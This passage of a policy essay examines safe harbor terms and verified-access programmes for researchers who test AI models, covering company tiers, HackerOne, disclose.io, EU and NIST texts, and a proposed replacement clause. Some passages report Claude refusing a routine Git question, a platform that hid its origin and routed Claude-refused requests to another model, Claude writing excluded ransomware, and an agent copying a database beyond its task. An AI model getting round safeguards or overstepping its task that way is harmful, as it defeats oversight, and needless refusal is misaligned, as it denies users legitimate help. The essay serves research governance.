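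| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Security controls and evidence of testing work, such as professional certificates | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government | The most dangerous authorized tests |

The companies make all of these decisions, though the US government has a part in Anthropic's top tier. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is vague and probably favours people who already have a reputation. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

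Independent researchers benefit least from both programmes, since individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. OpenAI's lowest tier keeps the standard restrictions on its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also classes both reverse engineering and penetration testing as offensive work, so it is uncertain whether Daybreak Blue would have prevented a hobbyist from being blocked in October.

University groups may find it awkward to apply for Anthropic's second tier, which requires different evidence from companies' in-house red teams, testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. A smaller firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent client work. A professor with three doctoral students doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, even if the university can apply as an organisation.

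More basically, the programmes cover only the use of AI for security work. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards and says that its usage policy "still applies in full". OpenAI also keeps its usage policies in force. Approval therefore does not help someone who tests whether Claude gives worse housing advice to people of one race, or who looks for jailbreaks that produce sexual images.

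Approval can be quick for people whose work does fit. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and getting a refusal. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later.

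Helton's approval excluded ransomware, but Claude still wrote some, and Helton concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was one person's test of an older model, and Anthropic has since added tiers and asked for more evidence. But even a thorough check of someone's identity and career can't establish what they will do next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also breaking into and extorting them. That person could have shown a reviewer a real record of helpful reports.

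OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards. That is a reasonable standard for granting access, but it also gives the company a reason to keep monitoring users afterwards. Both programmes leave some blocks in place after approval.

### When a company refuses or withdraws access

Verified access has some of the advantages of pre-review, which means judging a research project before it starts. Applicants learn whether they are approved before they have spent months on the work. But the companies mostly assess the applicant and the general type of work, so approval doesn't settle whether a particular test is acceptable. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its safe harbor for outside researchers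 uses much the same wording.

Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* also offered an appeal form and acknowledged that Anthropic expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current guidance includes neither the form nor that acknowledgement.

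Anthropic has also become less open about its reasons. An earlier October version of its guidance listed grounds on which it might refuse an organisation, including the legal environment the organisation operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The later version omits this list. Reapplying may still correct a simple mistake, but Anthropic doesn't have to explain or defend its first decision.

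OpenAI gives refused applicants less explanation and recourse. It says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check and then being told that the account might be ineligible. OpenAI replied that its verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher says that Anthropic had approved them instantly and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug, which is plausible, but OpenAI did not confirm one in the thread. OpenAI now accepts another attempt if its verification system offers one.

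OpenAI has confirmed a different error. It found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected, and apologised, writing "This was our error". It invited these users to reapply but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes having access for more than a month, losing it because of the fault and then failing the new check. Another user dates the loss to August 19. OpenAI has confirmed the fault but not these users' stories. People who had planned work around an approval lost it through no fault of their own and had to ask the same company to decide again.

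Organisations that join OpenAI's programme take on a financial risk too. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access terms, customers must cover the company's third-party liabilities and legal fees if someone uses their credentials in violation of those terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A university's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to accept that risk.

### Blocking suspected biological weapons research

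The case for letting a company act quickly is strongest in biology. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic had banned the accounts involved.

One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. They also planned to infect live animals repeatedly and keep the most harmful variants. Such work could help develop vaccines, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute.

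Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. The platform hid where its traffic came from and was built to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic was right not to wait for a hearing, because an engineered virus can't be recalled, while an honest virologist who loses access to Claude for a few weeks can still do most of the same work. But the report is weaker support for giving a company the final decision about someone's motives, because Anthropic did not claim to know them. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times'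 *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Anthropic often had a simpler reason to act, because the people in these cases had got around its rule against users in certain countries. It gives this as the reason for the bans in the two cases about venoms and toxins. An outsider could check whether someone used a false location without deciding what the toxins were for. But no outsider can check the published cases, because Anthropic also withheld the institutions, the countries and the details of the research. It had a decent reason, since identifying the scientists could have put them in danger.

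The classifiers were of limited use in the harder cases. They let most of the toxin work through because they are designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that software can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that it can safely offer its best biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An institution's name is therefore useful evidence, but a company that relied on it alone would block a lot of harmless work.

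When the potential harm is large, blocking work can make sense even if the chance of danger is very small. Let p be the chance that the work is dangerous, H the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the block to an honest user. Blocking makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful block costs a virologist $10,000 and that stopping a real weapons project prevents $10 billion of harm. The company should then block the work if the chance of a weapons project is above about one in a million. If a wrongful block costs someone modifying a TV $1,000 and the harm at stake is $100,000, the chance of harm would have to be above about 1%, which is ten thousand times higher.

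H is smaller if the user can move to another company's model, as the chikungunya platform was built to do. C depends partly on the appeal. It is much smaller if an honest user can get a wrongful block corrected in two days than if the user waits months for a reply that cites no rule. A company that wants to block people on slight suspicion therefore has a strong reason to offer them a fast and fair appeal.

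## Written criteria that could replace company discretion

An appeal only helps a researcher who can show that the company misapplied a rule, and a sole-discretion clause provides few rules to cite. Several groups have written criteria that could replace it. Each draft has gaps, but together they contain most of what a fair clause would need.

### What makes a criterion fair to both sides

A fair criterion mainly concerns what the researcher did. Judging researchers by who they are is quick, but it shuts out capable outsiders and can let in criminals with good references. Motive matters more than identity, but nobody can observe it directly. A ban on offering to sell a flaw catches much of the bad faith that a test of motive would, and such offers leave evidence, such as emails to a buyer.

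According to disclose.io's blog, *Running With Scissors* (2026), Latvia asked for comments in August on a legal safe harbor that "protects outcomes, not intent". If that means judging researchers by results, it would be easy to apply but unfair to researchers who were unlucky. A careful test could still crash a server because of a fault that nobody knew about. The Justice Department's definition handles this better because it depends on whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm.

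Both sides should also be able to check a criterion against evidence. The company has its logs, and NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) advises researchers to document every stage of their work, even when they find nothing, so that they can show what they did and how they tried to limit harm if they are investigated. Both sides can check a rule such as "stop once you have reproduced the leak" against these records, but not one as vague as "behave responsibly".

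Researchers need to know the criteria before they start, but it is harder to inform people who find flaws by accident. NextJenSecurity says they range from professional system administrators to five-year-old gamers, and that nobody can expect them to know the industry's customs. Requiring registration before testing would exclude them all. Rules about what to do after finding a flaw, such as reporting it and not spreading the data, are fairer to them.

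Finally, the company should be able to change the criteria for future tests but not for work already done.

### HackerOne's terms for AI research

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* meets most of these requirements. It is a standard text that HackerOne's customers can add to their programmes for outside researchers. HackerOne (2026) launched it on January 20 to accompany its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which has covered security research since 2022.

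The AI statement protects people who test a system for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Racist housing advice is an unintended outcome, so the statement would protect a researcher who studies it, which Anthropic's policy does not do.

HackerOne's definition of security research, like the Justice Department's, covers people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing. Its AI definition drops that word and requires only that they do so "for the purposes of" such testing. This wording much more easily covers a doctoral student who also wants a thesis, or a journalist who also wants a story. HackerOne's guidance doesn't explain the difference, so it may not be deliberate, but a researcher's lawyer could still rely on it.

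The AI definition is narrower than the security definition about whose safety the research must serve. The researcher must use the results mainly to make that AI system or its users safer, whereas the security definition extends to the whole class of devices or services. Read literally, the AI wording leaves out work that mainly protects people who never use the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image or a tenant whose landlord consults a chatbot. A company is unlikely to rely on this gap, but adding "or people affected by it" would close it.

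HackerOne gives examples of conduct that "may be inconsistent" with good faith:

- withholding findings unless someone pays for them
- damaging systems unnecessarily, or taking sensitive data out of them
- reverse engineering, training on or otherwise duplicating the AI system to create a competing product.

These mostly describe conduct and are warnings rather than automatic exclusions. HackerOne tells researchers to ask the company first if they are unsure whether something would count.

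In return, the company treats the research as authorized and promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. It also waives, "on a limited basis", any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with the work. This waiver is the most valuable part for safety researchers. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will state, on request, that the research was done in good faith.

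The statement includes no promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that a company can't ban someone for breaking a rule it has waived, but an automated system might close the account before anyone considered the argument.

The protection also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts the statement for an assistant that runs on Claude, the bank can't authorize tests of Anthropic's model. The company also promises protection only for research "reported to us while this program is active". On a strict reading, someone who sends 5,000 hostile prompts and finds no flaw has nothing to report and so isn't protected. Telling the company that the test found nothing would probably solve this.

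### HackerOne's guidance on who decides

The AI statement contains no sole-discretion clause, but it doesn't name anyone else to settle disputes. In separate guidance, HackerOne writes that good faith should not be "unilaterally determined by an organization" because either side's first instinct about a particular action may be wrong. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, and that they look to best practices and standards if they can't.

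HackerOne adds that a company may not remove the safe harbor retroactively. It makes an exception for "clear evidence of bad faith activity", on the grounds that the safe harbor never applied in such a case. That reasoning is logical, but a company that also decides which evidence is clear could use the exception to take back almost any promise.

The bigger problem is that none of this is in the model statement. A company that adopts the statement has agreed to its text, not to HackerOne's explanation of it, and HackerOne tells customers that they are "wholly responsible" for their own programme rules. Anthropic's former programme included both the Gold Standard and a sole-discretion clause, a combination the guidance advises against. A researcher could still cite the guidance to show what the statement was meant to achieve, but would have a much better argument if HackerOne moved one sentence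 from the guidance into the statement.

The fallback to best practices works where researchers and companies already agree. Both accept, for example, that good faith doesn't allow downloading a whole customer database to prove that it is exposed. The fallback works less well for the timing of publication. *Running With Scissors* calls 90 days the "rational baseline" on which the industry has converged, while HackerOne's rules treat publication without the company's agreement as a last resort after 180 days. A researcher and a company in dispute could therefore each claim to be following best practice. Research on model behaviour has even less settled practice.

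It is unclear which AI developers have adopted the AI statement. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers when it launched the framework but did not name any company that had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Johnson asked for comment. Companies that adopt the statement display a badge on their programme pages, so a researcher can check whether it applies before starting.

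Uptake may be slow because customers have to switch the AI statement on, whereas HackerOne enables the Gold Standard by default for new programmes. Once the AI statement is on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which gives researchers a little protection if a company suddenly changes its mind. HackerOne also tells companies that adoption could benefit them, because some privacy laws may not treat access they authorized as a reportable data breach. HackerOne sells these programmes, so it has an interest in making adoption sound attractive.

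### Other drafts and official guidance

Longpre and colleagues had drafted a set of mutual commitments for companies and researchers almost two years earlier. Under their draft, a company would promise not to "threaten or bring" legal action. HackerOne's statement doesn't mention threats, an important omission because most legal threats that researchers report never lead to a lawsuit. The company would also make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, and would reinstate any accounts it had penalised by mistake.

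Researchers would also have to test only systems within the policy's scope, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or destroying data. They would have to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing it would be illegal. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. These duties are nearly all about conduct. They are not much stricter than the rules OpenAI already had, which Longpre and colleagues refer readers to for a longer list.

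Disclose.io publishes free legal terms that any company may copy. In its standard safe harbor, a company declares that research done according to the company's policy is "conducted in good faith", so nobody makes a separate finding about the researcher's motive. The company also promises not to take legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations", which protects researchers who try to comply but make a mistake.

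A shorter version in disclose.io's *Framework — Terms* authorizes research by anyone who makes "a good faith effort to comply" with the policy. Anthropic's safe harbor is similarly lenient, except that Anthropic decides who made the effort. So a company can forgive honest mistakes without reserving sole discretion. But disclose.io wrote both texts for security research, and a company that wanted to protect work on biased or harmful output would have to extend them.

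The European Union has the most detailed official text. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter. The chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators over their testing or what they publish. Its glossary doesn't define retaliation, but technical retaliation presumably includes closing an evaluator's account.

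An evaluator keeps this protection by meeting five conditions:

- not intentionally disrupting the model's availability, unless the company allows it
- not intentionally accessing or using sensitive user data in violation of EU law, and, after any access, collecting only what is necessary, not spreading it, and deleting it as soon as the law allows
- not intentionally using the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
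- not using the findings to threaten anyone
- following the company's published disclosure procedure.

These conditions are well drafted. The repeated word "intentionally" protects people who have accidents. The condition on threats usefully exempts disclosure under an agreed timeline, so a researcher who tells the company when the paper will appear isn't making a threat. The company's procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the danger.

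But very few researchers qualify. The promise covers only evaluators to whom a company gives free access for monitoring a model after release, so it doesn't cover a student with an ordinary account. The company chooses the evaluators using criteria that it publishes. They can be individuals, but they must be financially and managerially independent of the company. The code applies only to the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to come from about 5 to 15 developers. It focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It also mentions discrimination among the wider risks that companies should consider, so a company could choose someone to study bias but wouldn't have to.

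*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second public draft released in January 2025 by NIST, the US national standards agency, recommends a broader but less detailed promise. It advises developers to publish a safe harbor policy committing not to sue external safety researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. The draft explicitly treats weaknesses in a model's safeguards as flaws, so jailbreaks are included. Bias fits less well because the draft is about deliberate misuse.

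NIST doesn't define good faith in the draft's glossary or recommend who should judge it. A company could therefore follow the advice and still keep a clause that lets it alone decide what counts as good faith. The advice is also voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, has proposed writing protections for AI researchers into law.

| Text | Covers harmful or biased output? | Protects accounts? | Limit on delaying publication | Who decides good faith |
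|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, AI statement, launched January 2026 | Yes | No explicit promise | None | Names nobody; separate guidance opposes a decision by the company alone |
| Longpre and colleagues, March 2024 | Yes | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Agreed period, usually 90 days | Not the company at its sole discretion |
| Disclose.io, standard safe harbor, undated | No | No explicit promise | Depends on the company's policy | Names nobody; good faith follows from keeping the rules |
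| EU code, July 2025 | Yes, for large-scale risks | Yes | 30 business days, with exceptions | Names nobody |
| NIST, draft of January 2025 | Yes, if it could lead to misuse | Yes | Left to the company | Names nobody |

### How large companies compare with the model terms

Disclose.io's maturity model ranks companies on six levels, from having no way to report a flaw to offering a full safe harbor with a deadline for disclosure. On June 20, 2026, disclose.io used it to grade the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. It found no reporting channel at 46 companies and only a contact address at 29. Another 18 had a basic disclosure policy, and six had a partial safe harbor. Only Procter & Gamble had a full safe harbor, and no company reached the top level.

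To grade each company, disclose.io looked up its security contact file, its entry in disclose.io's own directory and its pages on the main bug bounty platforms. Where software could read the company's policy, disclose.io checked it for a promise not to sue, explicit authorization with waivers of the relevant laws and terms, and a disclosure deadline. But it graded only 22 companies directly from their policies. For most of the others, it relied on its directory or on whether a reporting channel existed.

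Some of the grades look wrong. Microsoft received a "basic" grade, although the text quoted as evidence refers to a separate Microsoft document called a legal safe harbor. The evidence for Nationwide, an American insurer, includes a British email address that seems to belong to an unrelated bank. The count of seven companies with some kind of safe harbor is therefore probably too low.

The grades are also a poor guide to who decides whether research was done in good faith. The insurer Travelers got credit for a partial safe harbor under terms written by Synack, a security testing company. Synack promises not to sue if it concludes "in our sole discretion" that a report complies with its rules. Procter & Gamble got the best grade, although it lets researchers publish only with its written permission. The Fortune 100 includes Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the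 grading did not cover research on model behaviour. The grades are therefore decent evidence that full safe harbors are rare among big companies, but weak evidence about sole-discretion clauses at AI developers.

### A replacement for the sole-discretion clause

A developer could combine the best parts of these texts in a clause like this one, where the numbers of days are only suggestions:

> You may test our AI systems, including for output that our usage policy forbids, except on subjects we list as needing permission first. We authorize this research and waive any of our terms that would prohibit it, as long as you:
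>
> 1. use only your own accounts, or accounts whose owners have agreed;
> 2. plan your tests to avoid harming people or disrupting the service, and stop if you see that they are doing either;
> 3. look at no more of other people's data than you need to show the flaw, report it within three days, and delete it once we confirm your report, or after 30 days if we don't;
> 4. report flaws to us, send a reminder after 60 days if we haven't replied, and wait 90 days before publishing, or longer if we explain in writing why publication would put people in serious danger;
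> 5. do not sell or exploit a flaw, demand money for your report or your silence, or use our model's output to train a competing model.
>
> If you meet these conditions, you acted in good faith. We will presume that you met them unless we show a material breach, meaning one that did serious harm, could easily have done so, or was part of an attempt to profit from the flaw. Before taking legal action, we will send you our reasons and evidence and give you 14 days to reply, unless we need an emergency court order. The conditions in force when you began a test apply to that test even if we later change them, and we can't withdraw your protection at our discretion.

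The important change from Anthropic's wording is that this clause puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show a breach to a judge or an independent reviewer. Its suspicions about a researcher's motives would not be enough without evidence of something the researcher did.

The definition of a material breach stops a company from using a trivial mistake to remove all protection. A researcher who publishes a harmless flaw on day 85 has broken the fourth condition but should not face a lawsuit for it. The clause restricts only legal action, so the company could still block an account while it investigates a suspected attack, or refuse to pay a bounty. A technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts, would need its own wording.

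The list of subjects that need permission is a concession to the companies, since no sensible developer would invite the whole public to extract instructions for making a virus. But a company could abuse the exception by listing every embarrassing subject, so it should give a reason for each entry. There are also tests that no company can authorize. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content can be a crime in some places, whatever the purpose.

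### Publication after 90 days of silence

This clause would protect the student who reported a flaw to Anthropic on June 1, heard nothing and published on August 30, provided that the student had also sent the reminder. The reminder takes almost no effort and removes the company's best excuse, that the report was lost. If the company had needed more time, it could have asked for it in writing.

The existing texts are less clear about when an evaluator could publish. HackerOne's AI statement has no deadline, and under its guidance both sides would have to look for a best practice, which could be 90 or 180 days. Under the commitments by Longpre and colleagues, 90 days is usual, but the two sides are supposed to agree on the period in advance, which is difficult if one of them never answers. An evaluator covered by the EU code could normally have published in mid-July.

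The drawback of this certainty is that customers could suffer if the flaw is still unfixed when the student publishes. NextJenSecurity suggests weighing how severe the flaw is, how hard it is to fix, whether the owner is willing and able to fix it, and whether the publication needs to include every detail. A student who followed this advice would describe the problem and leave out the steps for exploiting it. The company could make that a condition, but the two sides could then also argue about which details readers needed.

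### A commercial rival's test

Suppose a competing AI developer runs 2,000 jailbreak prompts on Claude, reports the ones that work, waits 90 days and publishes a comparison in which its own model does better. The developer plainly has a commercial motive, so it would fail a "solely" test, and a company with sole discretion would be tempted to call the whole exercise bad faith.

The replacement clause would protect the rival, because it met every condition. This seems right, since the flaws are just as real when a competitor finds them, and rivals have the money and skill to find more of them than a student does. If a rival exaggerates, publishing a reply is a better response than suing.

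HackerOne's AI statement would probably give the same answer, but less clearly. Its example of bad faith is copying a system to create a competing product, rather than simply being a competitor. But the statement also requires the rival to use the results primarily to promote safety, and a company could argue that the rival used them primarily for advertising.

The rival's use of the transcripts is harder to judge. If it trains its next model on millions of Claude's answers, it has broken the fifth condition, and the logs would probably contain far more traffic than a jailbreak test needs. If it uses the test to find and fix the same weakness in its own model, everyone benefits. A less clear case is a rival that trains its own safety filter on a few hundred of Claude's harmful answers. The clause forbids using output to train "a competing model", and a filter may or may not be part of one.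 A developer that wants rivals to fix shared flaws should expressly allow this use.

### Accidental access to user data

Suppose a researcher is testing how an assistant handles long conversations, and the assistant produces what looks like another customer's medical letter. The researcher stops, reports it the same day with a screenshot that hides the name, and deletes the letter when the company replies. This would count as good faith under every text that deals with the situation, and under the replacement clause.

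A leak is harder to prove with a language model than with an ordinary website, because models invent convincing documents and one letter doesn't prove that anything leaked. The company may dismiss the report as a hallucination unless the researcher can show that the patient is real or that the leak happens again. But Longpre and colleagues would have the researcher stop testing at once, and looking up the patient would invade their privacy further.

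A safer method is to plant a made-up letter in a second account and try to retrieve it from the first. This could prove the leak without exposing anyone else, although another attempt might still bring up a real person's data. The replacement clause would allow this test because it permits as much access as the researcher needs to show the flaw. It would not protect someone who went on to collect 200 real letters, and the company should be able to tell the two cases apart from its logs.

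The researcher also has to delete the data without destroying the evidence. NextJenSecurity recommends deleting confidential data after disclosing the flaw and keeping a record of the deletion. The record would help the researcher answer a later accusation, but it would not stop the patient from suing.

### Where judgement remains

Someone would still have to decide what counts as "serious harm" and how much data a researcher "needs". Examples would help more than longer definitions. A company could publish short, anonymised summaries of past decisions so that researchers know whether, say, ten records were too many. It could also replace some judgements with numbers, such as a limit on requests per minute, if it accepts that attackers will see them too.

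Motive would also still matter. A person who appears to meet every condition while secretly negotiating to sell the flaw has acted in bad faith, and the company may find out only months later. The clause covers this case by treating an attempt to profit from a flaw as a material breach, whenever the evidence is found. This does not remove protection retroactively, because the researcher broke a condition that was in force at the time.

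The most difficult cases may involve researchers who let AI agents do the testing. NextJenSecurity warns that automation can conflict with the aim of minimising harm, particularly when the tool is poorly tested. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to check one login page, and overnight it gets in and copies a customer database. The researcher didn't intend this, but "the agent did it" can't be a complete defence, because any attacker could claim the same. The fairest test is probably whether the researcher planned for the possibility, for example by restricting which systems the agent could reach and by watching what it did. People will reasonably disagree about how much supervision was enough, and the company whose database the agent copied is badly placed to judge this.

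## Independent review of disputed cases

If the company is badly placed to judge a dispute, somebody outside it has to hear the evidence. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In pre-review, an outside organisation approves researchers before they start. In post-review, an outsider hears appeals from researchers whose accounts the company has suspended. Both proposals concern accounts, and they expect courts to settle disputes about the legal safe harbor. But a company could let the same reviewer decide both kinds of dispute, since the evidence would be mostly the same.

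### Approval by universities and nonprofits

Under pre-review, an AI company lets universities, government bodies or civil society groups decide which researchers may use its API. Each organisation gets its own keys, so the company can trace every request to the organisation responsible. That organisation answers for any misuse, so a university has something to lose if a doctoral student it vouched for turns out to be a fraud.

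Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot programme through which AI developers already give researchers free credits. The programme would help choose the partners, including nonprofits and universities abroad. In social media research, the University of Michigan has already acted as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

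This design makes it harder for a company to favour friendly researchers, because the company no longer picks them individually. But as Longpre and colleagues admit, a company could still accept only a few partners or leave out the critical ones.

Universities may also be more cautious than the companies. Longpre and colleagues don't say what answering for misuse would involve. If universities only risk losing their keys, many will probably take part, although one reckless student could then cut off everybody else's work. If they have to pay damages, their lawyers may reject the projects most likely to cause trouble, including a lot of useful jailbreak research. A sensible agreement would have the company suspend the individual first and act against the university only after repeated failures.

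### The appeal procedure, step by step

In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketch a procedure that combines registration in advance with an independent appeal.

1. **Registration.** Researchers give their names, API key, institution and proof that they belong to it. They also describe the focus and timeline of the study and list the sensitive topics that would break the usage policy. Later they report any flaws through the same system, so the company can match each report to a project.
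2. **Cross-check.** When the company flags an account, it looks for a matching registration. If it finds none, it can suspend the account.
3. **Eligibility.** If it finds one, it asks three questions. Does the account belong to someone at a recognised research institution? Do the violations fit the registered topics and timeline? Is there any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing too early?
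4. **Suspension with reasons.** A company that still has concerns after satisfactory answers can suspend the account. It then has to contact the institution or the supervisor and justify the suspension.
5. **Appeal.** The researcher can appeal, "ideally" to an impartial outsider who applies published criteria within a fair period, such as 30 days. The company can also ask the heads of the researcher's department whether they stand by the work.

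The question about topics and timeline is the best part of this procedure because reviewers can answer it by comparing two records instead of judging sincerity. Suppose a student registers a study of housing discrimination for March to June. Sending 3,000 prompts about landlords and race in April would fit the registration, but asking for ransomware in August would not. The comparison is less reliable when research changes direction. A student who discovers in April that the same trick also produces malware would be off topic, so researchers would need a quick way to amend their plans.

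Before the appeal, the company still decides whether an account looks suspicious and whether the researcher's answers are good enough. It can suspend the researcher even if the answers satisfy it. Longpre and colleagues don't say who would pay the outside reviewer or whether the company would have to follow the reviewer's decision. The letter to the supervisor could also damage a student's reputation, even if the appeal succeeds, because a large AI company would have told a head of department that the student may have misused its model.

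The company also learns from registrations what its critics plan to test. It could then fix the behaviour before the study measures it, which would help users but hide how long the problem had lasted. A third party could instead hold the registrations and open one only when the company flags the account linked to it.

The procedure is hardest on researchers without an institution. It gives them no clear way to pass the first eligibility question, and if they can't register, the company can suspend them without asking anything else. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney suspended, is one of the paper's authors but is listed without an affiliation, so he would probably have failed that question. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting nonprofits with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, a network that works on African languages, which could sponsor independent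 researchers. A company could also accept a history of responsible reports in place of an affiliation.

### Regulators that vet researchers

In the European Union, public authorities carry out a form of pre-review. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve the researchers. For most of these companies, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

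Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, show that they need it, study systemic risk in the EU, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Researchers can prove most of this with documents, and nobody has to judge whether they are sincere.

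Once the Irish regulator has issued a formal request on a researcher's behalf, the company "shall provide access", according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

So far this system has produced very little access. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's portal opened. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, which had only an advisory role. The Irish regulator refused the application on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven criteria. The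 team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September they had still not approved any, according to a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. Two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's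 AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for data, so Weller was probably right that no applications had been approved.

The strict requirements are partly reasonable, because these researchers want private data about millions of people. A regulator could use a much lighter check for researchers who only want to send prompts from their own accounts. Still, the Dutch team waited almost four months for a refusal, while Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier of verified access within two days. Researchers could be worse off with an independent reviewer that takes months than with a biased one that answers quickly.

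### Outside appeals against social media companies

Article 21 of the same law provides a form of post-review. Users who disagree with a platform's decision about their content or account can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays for the procedure, and users pay little or nothing. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success.

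Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received 12,400 eligible disputes and made more than 10,200 decisions. In nearly 3,000 of those decisions, it saw the disputed content, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of these cases. In the remaining 72% of all decisions, the user won by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Decisions took 65 days on average.

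The 59% figure is not the platforms' error rate, because people who take a case to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average, and many of these disputes were about harmful posts that a platform had left up. But users win less often when platforms review their own decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users succeeded in about 30% of 165 million internal appeals. Outside reviewers evidently catch decisions that the companies would have kept.

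Account suspensions are the closest comparison for AI researchers, and here the system mostly failed. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but was able to review the content in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. In most of the disputes it couldn't review, the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some said they couldn't find it, and some sent only the user's profile text.

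A default win may not get the account back, because the decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage in good faith. Eder and colleagues found that the final outcome in User Rights' cases matched the body's view nearly 90% of the time at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms.

An independent reviewer of AI research would face the same problem, because the company holds the logs. The review would need a penalty for companies that don't respond, which the EU system lacks. For example, a developer could agree in its policy that a researcher keeps the legal safe harbor if the developer doesn't send the reviewer its evidence within 14 days.

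### Which EU rules reach AI chatbots

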